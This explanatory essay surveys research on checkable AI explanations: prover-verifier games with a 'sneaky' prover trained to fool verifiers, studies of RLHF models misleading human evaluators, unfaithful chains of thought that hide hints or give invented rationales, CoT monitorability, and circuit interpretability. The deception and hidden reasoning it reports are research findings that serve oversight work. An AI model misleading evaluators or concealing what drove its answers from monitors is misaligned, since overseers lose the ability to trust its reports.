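The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for its other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If the score is m points above average, the reward is m or −m:

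| Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, score above average | m | −m |
| Wrong answer, score above average | −m | m |
| Any answer, score not above average | −1 | −1 |

A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes a training example in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find subtler tricks. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it was writing that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 years old and her father is 5 × 15 = 75.

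The mistake in the later solution is in turning the words into numbers. The arithmetic is right, but the answer is for a different family from the one in the question. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake, just as the loan officer could not find hers by rechecking her reasoning.

### What makes a solution checkable

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions:

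- **Completeness:** the helpful prover always writes correct solutions, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Real models can only approximate this, so the researchers measured how hard the verifier was to fool. They trained new sneaky provers to attack it and counted the training steps needed to succeed. Attacks generally took longer after more rounds. After the first round, no attack on verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size succeeded within 8,000 steps.

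When the verifier was only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote rambling nonsense. The solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases.

In these conditions, "correct" refers only to the final answer, which a program compares with the known one. The training doesn't grade the reasoning directly, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out counts as correct. Checkability is therefore a weaker standard than verifying, which requires every step to follow. A verifier too weak to solve the problems itself will presumably have to rely on the steps, but the definition doesn't require this.

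### How well people judged the solutions

In the main test with people, 75 participants made 15,983 judgements. They had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper, and saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. Kirchner and colleagues plot these results but do not give the percentages. By the end, the prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and people judged the two models' solutions about equally well. Over the whole of training, the game prevented a loss of legibility but did not make solutions easier to judge.

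The incorrect solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes. Only an earlier pilot used deliberately wrong solutions. Its ten participants had a minute for each solution and caught a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's errors, but that share fell over the rounds. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have grown tired or improved with practice.

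If the decline is real, it is a problem for the method. Kirchner and colleagues write that outputs are legible to people only if people "can't be fooled by similar-looking incorrect outputs". The verifier could keep up with the sneaky prover because it had trained on tricks from previous rounds, but people had no such training. The helpful and sneaky provers are also the same model with different instructions, so a developer who released the helpful prover might be releasing a model that had practised misleading people.

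Training for legibility also produced lower accuracy than training on correctness alone, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the earlier results at about 60% accuracy for the game and 80% for correctness alone. According to OpenAI, the game achieved half the improvement that came from training on correctness alone.

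### Letting a second model write the solution out

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the loss of accuracy by training one model to find the answer and another to turn its rough working into a readable solution. They also had safety in mind, since training the first model to make its working readable might teach it to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee built a version of this in February 2026. They first train a solver only to get right answers, then leave it unchanged. A translator receives the problem and the solver's working and rewrites the solution for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. In its sneaky role, it also receives the true answer and must argue for a different one.

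This separates being checkable from being right. A translator can meet Kim and Lee's conditions even if the solver often makes mistakes, provided that the verifier accepts its translations when the answer is right and rejects them when it is wrong. They prove a theorem about an idealised game in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring solutions and the translator then responds as well as it can. The game is in equilibrium, so that neither side can gain by changing its strategy, exactly when:

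- the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer,
- the verifier accepts every right answer from the faithful translator, and
- the verifier rejects every wrong answer, however the translator argues for it.

An easy part of the proof shows that if a sneaky translator's arguments all score zero in equilibrium, then no argument for a wrong answer can score above zero. If one did, the translator could gain by switching to it.

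"Faithful" here means only that the final answers match, which is a narrow form of behavioural faithfulness. The theorem also doesn't limit the verifier's abilities. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would meet the conditions by looking only at the last line, and the translator could write anything above it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the written steps are useful to a reader.

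In the experiment, the solver and translator were versions of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and the verifier was smaller still. Kim and Lee tested them on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The comparison with the ordinary game may exaggerate the benefit, because the prover in that game had to write its readable solution without any rough working first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score.

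They judged legibility from samples, without testing the translations on people. In these samples, the solutions generally became shorter and more structured. In one sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. Before training, the translator wrote that 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it still gave the figures 42 and 126, but wrote the answer 168 without writing out the addition.

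The sneaky translator's solution from the same round contains the same two steps and then gives the answer as 126. To tell which answer is right, a reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the addition herself. That is easy here, but in a harder problem she might need the missing step. This sample shows that a shorter solution can be harder to verify because its steps no longer lead to its answer, though one sample can't show how often this happens.

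### When training rewards approval

Both games need problems with known answers. Without them, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a reward model to imitate those judgements, then train the original model to score well with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

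One task was to answer questions about long stories. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could look at the story, had three minutes to judge each answer. Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies.

In the other task, programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. A pilot had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

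The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings, but the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. People also became worse at telling right from wrong:

| Setting | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
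| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The evaluators worked at least as hard after training as before. On the stories, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The wrong programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so the students relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

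Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The model being trained could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and in their rerun it ended up answering with the same letter about 98% of the time.

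Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using full stories, a newer model and room for it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but still did not fall as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the tests with people. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, though they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

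Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies also have to cut long texts and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents.

The figures are good evidence about those particular models, because the evaluators in the original study could read the stories and were still misled, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. In the original story experiment, neither the model nor the reward model had enough information to know the right answer, and in the corrected one both did. Supervising a more capable system differs from both, because the system may know the answer when its evaluator doesn't. Google DeepMind's experiment, in which a model learned to exploit a weaker judge, is closer to that case, but its judge was another model.

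### From a small model's check to a person's understanding

A solution that a small model can check is not necessarily one a person can follow, and a person who can follow it does not necessarily understand it. In Kirchner and colleagues' main test, training against the verifier preserved people's accuracy, which partly supports the inference that people can follow what a small model can check. But a version of the game that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier also made verifiers harder to fool, without significantly improving people's judgements. That result comes from the flawed pilot, but it is a reason not to assume that whatever helps the verifier will help people.

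The main test also measured people's verdicts, not whether they followed the steps. Someone can solve the problem about Shawna's father in her head and compare her answer, 45, with the last line of the solution. She would have to rely on the steps if the problem were too hard for her, but the experiment included no such problems. Short steps may also not be enough for a reliable verdict. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges sometimes spotted invalid arguments, but their views of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

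None of these studies measured whether people understood why an answer was right. A verifier should accept both the inductive proof and the pairing proof of the formula for 1 + 2 + ... + n, so the game doesn't reward a prover more for the pairing proof, which explains the formula. It might even favour induction, because routine algebra is easy to check. Still, legible writing probably helps readers understand as well as check. The students in Wen and colleagues' study couldn't follow the tangled programs, so they had to rely on tests, which made them easier to mislead.

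Kirchner and colleagues were fairly careful about this distinction. They describe a legible explanation as one that people can fully understand, in the sense that they would spot any errors. They also say that judging correctness is only one way to measure legibility, and mention others from research on programming, such as tracing what a program does or summarising its purpose. In their view, "correctness is more important than understanding" when the stakes are high. OpenAI's summary goes further, presenting the method as a way to make outputs "easy to understand and verify".

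A test of understanding would have to ask readers to do something new with a solution. In another of Kirchner and colleagues' problems, Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each. An examiner could ask how much more wall they could paint for the same money. The answer is 50 square feet, because three gallons cover 1,200. A reader who sees why the solution rounds up to whole gallons can work this out, but one who has only checked each calculation may not know how.

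The test should use problems that readers can't already solve, or they may answer from prior knowledge. It should also compare people who read the checkable solution with people who saw only the answer and people who read a solution from a model trained only for correctness. Without those comparisons, a good score might not be due to how the solution was written.

Even a translation that passed such a test might not show how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee instruct the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the translator's reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score. If the solver guessed correctly, the translator could earn the full reward by inventing a sound derivation.

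This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a conference organiser can check a schedule for clashes against fixed records without knowing how an AI system drew it up. It matters to someone who wants to predict how the solver will handle the next problem, or to find out whether it used information it should have ignored. She needs an explanation of the solver, and the translation explains only the answer. The solver's rough working is a more direct source, though it too may leave out what produced the answer.

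## The reasoning a model writes down

A chain of thought is text that a language model writes before its answer, and it usually reads as an explanation of that answer. People first got models to write it by prompting them to think out loud, which improved the answers. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do it at length. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that this training mostly rewards the final result rather than the text before it. The text can therefore contain things that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in its answer, such as an intention to cheat.

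A reader can judge from the text whether the written reasoning supports the answer, but not whether it describes how the model reached that answer. The argument may be clear and valid even if the model used a different process.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Every step is correct, and anyone who learned addition at school can follow it.

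The researchers also traced the network's activity, using an approximate copy whose parts are easier to interpret. They found two paths working in parallel:

| Path | Result |
|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 comes to about 92. |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carries a 1. Lindsey and colleagues found the same paths when they traced the answer within the conversation itself, so Claude wrongly described how it had just done that sum.

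They attribute the mismatch to training, in which Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data but developed its way of adding separately. Testing Claude on more sums could not have revealed the mismatch, because carrying gives the same result as the two paths on every sum that Claude gets right. Claude's description is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, as the loan explanation was on the tested records.

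Tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The copy also doesn't match the original network exactly, so they tested their findings by altering the original. For example, Claude uses the same last-digit path to complete a journal citation whose year depends on adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the part for 6 + 9 with the part for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

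Claude described the sum after answering, so its description was not strictly a chain of thought. The same paper includes a chain-of-thought example in which Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. Claude can't work out that cosine directly. It gave the value as 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4, but the tracing showed that it had found 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's figure, Claude's reasoning arrived at the new figure. A reader can't detect this by checking that 0.8 × 5 = 4, because the multiplication is correct.

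Other chains of thought are faithful. When the problem involved the square root of 0.64, the tracing showed that Claude did use the square root of 64. It reached the right answer even when the user suggested a wrong one.

### Planting a hint

Tracing single answers is slow, so many researchers use a test that needs only the model's text. They ask a question with and without a hint toward a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they look for a mention of the hint in the chain of thought. Turpin and colleagues did roughly this in 2023, according to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. They built sets of similar cases that differed in one biasing feature, which affected the answers but did not appear in the reasoning.

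Anthropic later tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with hints such as a piece of code that accepts only answer A, a label giving the answer as A, or a remark that a Stanford professor thinks it is A. Claude often used these hints without mentioning them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got the same results in a follow-up described in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suspected that the results depended on the hints being so easy, since a model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything down.

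METR then wrote 131 clues, from easy to hard, and paired them with maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. Some clues were too complex for the model to use without written steps. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed its working.

This result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. If the clue is that the answer equals 7 + 8 × 2, a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then add 7 to get 23. METR counts this as faithful because the steps are visible, although the model gave a false account of where the numbers came from. On a stricter definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR also had to prompt the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many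 of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that this prompting may have produced more mentions than usual.

METR also tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue. A second model, which saw the problem and the chain of thought but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine solutions. It did almost as well with the easiest clues, which the models often didn't mention. Presumably it noticed when a chain of thought reached the right answer without solving the problem. So checking the argument can expose an unfaithful chain of thought if the model has no valid argument to give in place of the real reason.

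Models can also write unfaithful reasoning without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and change their arguments to justify it.

### Hint tests on newer models

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports hint tests on 12 open-weight models. By an approximate keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. A user who sees only the answer and the reasons given with it may therefore miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its chain of thought.

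In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 questions that each model could usually answer. They used hints that pointed to wrong answers. Simple hints gave the answer outright, while complex ones encoded it. For example, a complex hint might number the letters from A = 0 and define the answer as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hinted answer is C.

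When a simple hint pointed to a wrong answer, all 11 models chose that answer without mentioning the hint more often than they chose it with no hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the increase was at most 5 points, and models that followed these hints usually wrote out the decoding. The sample is small, and Dhoot and Hao point out that models may have ignored the complex hints because they could not or would not decode them, so the low figure doesn't prove that models are generally open about their reasoning.

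Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, so any readable account must leave most of them out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Allowing the models more computation raised the share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings.

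An omission doesn't necessarily make the rest of an explanation false, but some omissions matter more than others. If a lender's model used both debts and postcodes, an explanation that mentioned only debts would be true but useless to an applicant who wanted to know whether her address had counted against her.

### Using explanations to predict behaviour

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) expected hint tests to become less informative as models get better at resisting hints. The large effect on GPT-5.5 suggests this hasn't happened yet. They instead measured how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case, which is one test of understanding philosophers have proposed.

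They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

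If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Across the 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about itself that outsiders lack. The conclusions were the same when Mayne and colleagues used chains of thought in place of the explanations meant for users.

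But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The principle is easy to understand and supports the first choice, but the model can't have followed it both times.

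A good score shows that an explanation contains information about a model's behaviour, but not that the model's internal steps match the explanation. For example, someone who believed that Claude carries the 1 would predict its sums very well, even if Claude added the numbers another way.

### When a model has to write the steps down

Chains of thought are better evidence about a model when the model could not have reached its answer without them. Korbak and colleagues, more than 40 researchers from competing companies, universities and government, made this argument in July 2025. It starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. For each piece of text a transformer produces, information passes through its layers from first to last and can't return to an earlier layer. This limits how many steps can build on one another. To use a result from a late layer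 in an earlier one, the model has to write it down and read it again.

One of Dhoot and Hao's harder hints shows why this matters. The calculation starts with 3 and repeats the same step three times, multiplying by 83, adding 15, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. The results are 70, 5 and 42, and dividing 42 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C. Each round needs the result of the one before, so a model that can't do all three internally must write something down along the way.

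Researchers can test whether a model is using what it wrote by changing the text partway through. If they replaced the 70 with 71 and the model continued from there, it would get 88, then 44, and answer A. If it still answered C, it would have reached that answer some other way, even though its original steps were a valid argument for C.

The argument has gaps, most of which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. A model may write down some of its reasoning and do the rest internally, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning. A model that needs to write may also not need to write anything readable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes models for which producing more text allows more computation, even though the words don't reflect that computation. Korbak and colleagues reply that models learn from human writing and so tend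 to use words much as people do.

They called the property fragile because developers could lose it in several ways:

- Heavier training on results alone could let the text drift away from ordinary language.
- Rewarding the text for being short or inoffensive could make it less faithful.
- Training the final answers to please people could also change the text before them, since the same weights produce both.
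- New designs could let models reason at length without writing.

Later measurements support both parts of the argument. Dhoot and Hao found that most models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. A task that makes one model show its working may therefore reveal nothing about another. The change is larger in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on competition maths problems rated by how long they take people. The institute estimated that, without writing any steps, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes people 3.6 minutes. For Astra, the estimate was 30.9 minutes, though it may have seen some of the problems in training.

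OpenAI also measured how much a second model could learn about Astra's behaviour from its chain of thought, and found a substantial decrease compared with earlier models. Most of the decrease came from shorter or empty chains of thought. The gap mostly closed when the text was longer, but it remained in some tests. In a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". Checking the argument helps less here than in METR's maths problems, because a health question may have plausible arguments for more than one answer. However, Astra's final answers to these questions cited the planted change more often than its predecessor's did.

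In the same evaluations, a second model still detected much more when it could read Astra's reasoning than when it could see only the actions and answers. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed to write down. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have reported growing difficulties with their recent models, but none of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

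### Which uses need a true report

Whether an unfaithful chain of thought is a problem depends on what the reader wants from it.

| Purpose | What the text must provide |
|---|---|
| Checking a proof or calculation | A valid argument |
| Learning a method | A valid argument that the reader understands |
| Predicting the model's next answer | A true account of what its answers depend on |
| Finding out whether it used a forbidden factor | A true account that includes that factor |
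| Detecting misconduct | Enough true information to reveal it |

A child could learn to add from Claude's description of carrying, and it makes no difference that Claude adds another way.

Medicine and law are harder to place. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns that people increasingly rely on chains of thought in both fields. Arguments there are rarely conclusive, and someone who already favours a conclusion can support it with true statements and leave out the evidence against it. A doctor who examines all the evidence herself can treat the model's reasoning as a suggestion and judge it on its merits. But if she accepts a diagnosis partly because the reasoning seems careful, she is relying on the model's judgement, so it matters whether the patient's own guess influenced its answer.

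A written plan to cheat is good reason to investigate, even if the chain of thought is incomplete. An innocent chain of thought is much weaker evidence of good conduct, since the model may have done the relevant reasoning internally. It counts for more on tasks that the model can't do without writing, but someone has to establish which tasks those are for each new model. Astra, for example, can solve more maths problems without writing than its predecessor could.

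## Circuit explanations of what a network computes

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model from its internal calculations, so they don't depend on what the model writes about itself. They try to find which parts of a network produce a behaviour and what each part contributes. They call those parts and the connections between them a circuit. The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that is tiny by current standards.

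### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

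They measured this preference by the logit difference, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's. The average was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely.

According to Wang and colleagues, the model follows a three-step algorithm:

1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice.
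3. Output the name that is left.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. An attention head is a component that carries information from some words in the text to another position. When the model is about to predict the word after "to", for example, a head may draw mostly on "Mary". Wang and colleagues gave 26 of the heads seven roles:

| Type of head | Role in the example |
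|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Detects that "John" has appeared before |
| Previous token | Records, at the word after the first "John", which word came before it |
| Induction | Uses that record to detect the repetition in a second way |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover | Copies the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | Makes the name it finds less likely |
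| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, but replaced the signal from one head to one destination with the signal that head sends when the sentence names three unrelated people. If the logit difference fell sharply, that connection mattered. Three heads near the end of the network strongly pushed the output towards the right name. Four earlier heads controlled where those three attended. They continued tracing connections back in this way until they reached the heads that detect repetition.

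Further experiments tested what each type of head does. When the researchers fed single names through the name movers, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the heads that detect repetition mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Altering the position in their output did at least 88% as much damage as disrupting the S-inhibition heads directly, while altering only the name did less than 8% as much.

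### Removing parts of the network to test the account

If 26 heads perform the task, the model should still be able to do it without the others. The simplest way to remove a head is to set its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that later parts of the network may never normally receive. Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, replacing each removed head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three different names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next.

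With everything outside the circuit removed in this way, the logit difference was about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This is the circuit's faithfulness score. It measures whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, so it can't show that the researchers described each head correctly or found every head the model uses.

When the researchers removed all three name movers, they expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup name movers took over. A smaller circuit without these backups and the negative heads still came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. A circuit can therefore score well and still leave out part of the mechanism.

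Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the researchers removed heads at random or one type at a time. But a search for the worst combinations found some that left the circuit's logit difference 3.09 away from the model's, a gap equal to 87% of the model's original logit difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

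The experiments also left the network's other main components, its multilayer perceptrons, in place. The model can't do the task when the ones in every layer after the first are removed, so the 87% does not mean that the 26 heads account for 87% of the computation.

### How later work revised the account

Researchers still use the task as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because a one-word answer is easy to score. But they have revised much of the original explanation.

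Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative name movers help the model hedge its predictions. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined one of these heads across ordinary text and found that it has a more general function. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head makes that word less likely, which accounts for 76.9% of its effect. This also explains part of the backup behaviour, because there is less copying to suppress once the name movers are gone. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes circuits that largely agree with the original circuit but differ slightly depending on whether the sentence begins with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", which earlier work had treated as the same.

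The faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable choices of method. Removing individual connections instead of whole heads fits the original hypothesis best, but it gave a typical score well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

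The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before the circuit is compared with the full model or each sentence is scored separately. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the score is 100%. But the scores for the separate sentences are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues scored each sentence separately, they got much higher figures and a very wide spread, so a circuit that matches the model on average may not match it on many sentences.

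A different problem appeared when researchers changed the sentences. Wang and colleagues had used their explanation to predict that the model would do worse if both names appeared twice, for example because an extra sentence said that Mary had a good day. It did, ranking the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

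Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, then ran the circuit itself on similar sentences. The three-step algorithm should have no answer when both names are repeated, since it discards them both. These are the average logit differences they found:

| How often "Mary" appears | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
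|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did so well because researchers test it by removing everything outside it. This cuts the routes from most words to the heads that detect repetition, leaving only the route from the second "John". Those heads can then flag only "John", which is always the wrong answer. In the full model, they also receive information about the repeated "Mary", so the model's preference for "Mary" weakens.

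For these sentences, the list of heads was more accurate than the algorithm. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits, they found all the same heads with some extra connections. Someone who had learned the three steps would have known roughly where in the network to look, but been wrong about what the model does when "Mary" appears twice.

### Whether a network contains one explanation

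Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify scores like the 87% as measures of behavioural faithfulness because the scores compare outputs. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter, since the explanation's values for each layer must closely match the model's. The two kinds of faithfulness can differ, as in the sentences with two Marys, where the circuit and the full model both favour "Mary" but different information reaches their heads.

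Explanatory faithfulness requires the network to contain something for the explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network that performs well on new data contains a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Researchers can't compare their own explanation with it directly, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that scientific theories predict so much so well that their success would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Likewise, they argue, if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activity layer by layer and still holds when experiments alter that activity, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were wrong.

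In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how remarkable that coincidence would be. They trained a very small network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can do this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Or it could look separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and accept either. Both methods give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

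The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit. They ran each one with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, for a total of about 45,500.

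One neuron can have two readings, depending on what level of activity we count as "on", and its activity alone doesn't determine which cut-off to use. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "at least one input is 1" if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and "both inputs are 1" if we raise the cut-off to 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that might carry each algorithm's intermediate results. To test a candidate group, they ran the network on one input, replaced the group's activity with its activity on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. The ambiguity therefore also affects explanations that pass a test of cause and effect inside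 the network, not only those that match its outputs.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for large models that use the same neurons for many tasks. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear needs to show why.

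Ayonrinde and Jaburi could still maintain that the network has a single complete explanation. Some of the 85 circuits may be backups for one another, like the spare name movers in GPT-2 small, and a complete explanation could include them all. They could also say that the neuron in the example computes a number from 0 to 2, and that calling it a gate is the researcher's simplification. But taken to its conclusion, this reply makes the network's entire arithmetic the one true explanation, and researchers have had that from the start. Any shorter explanation requires choosing what to leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this elsewhere in their paper, where they argue that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes.

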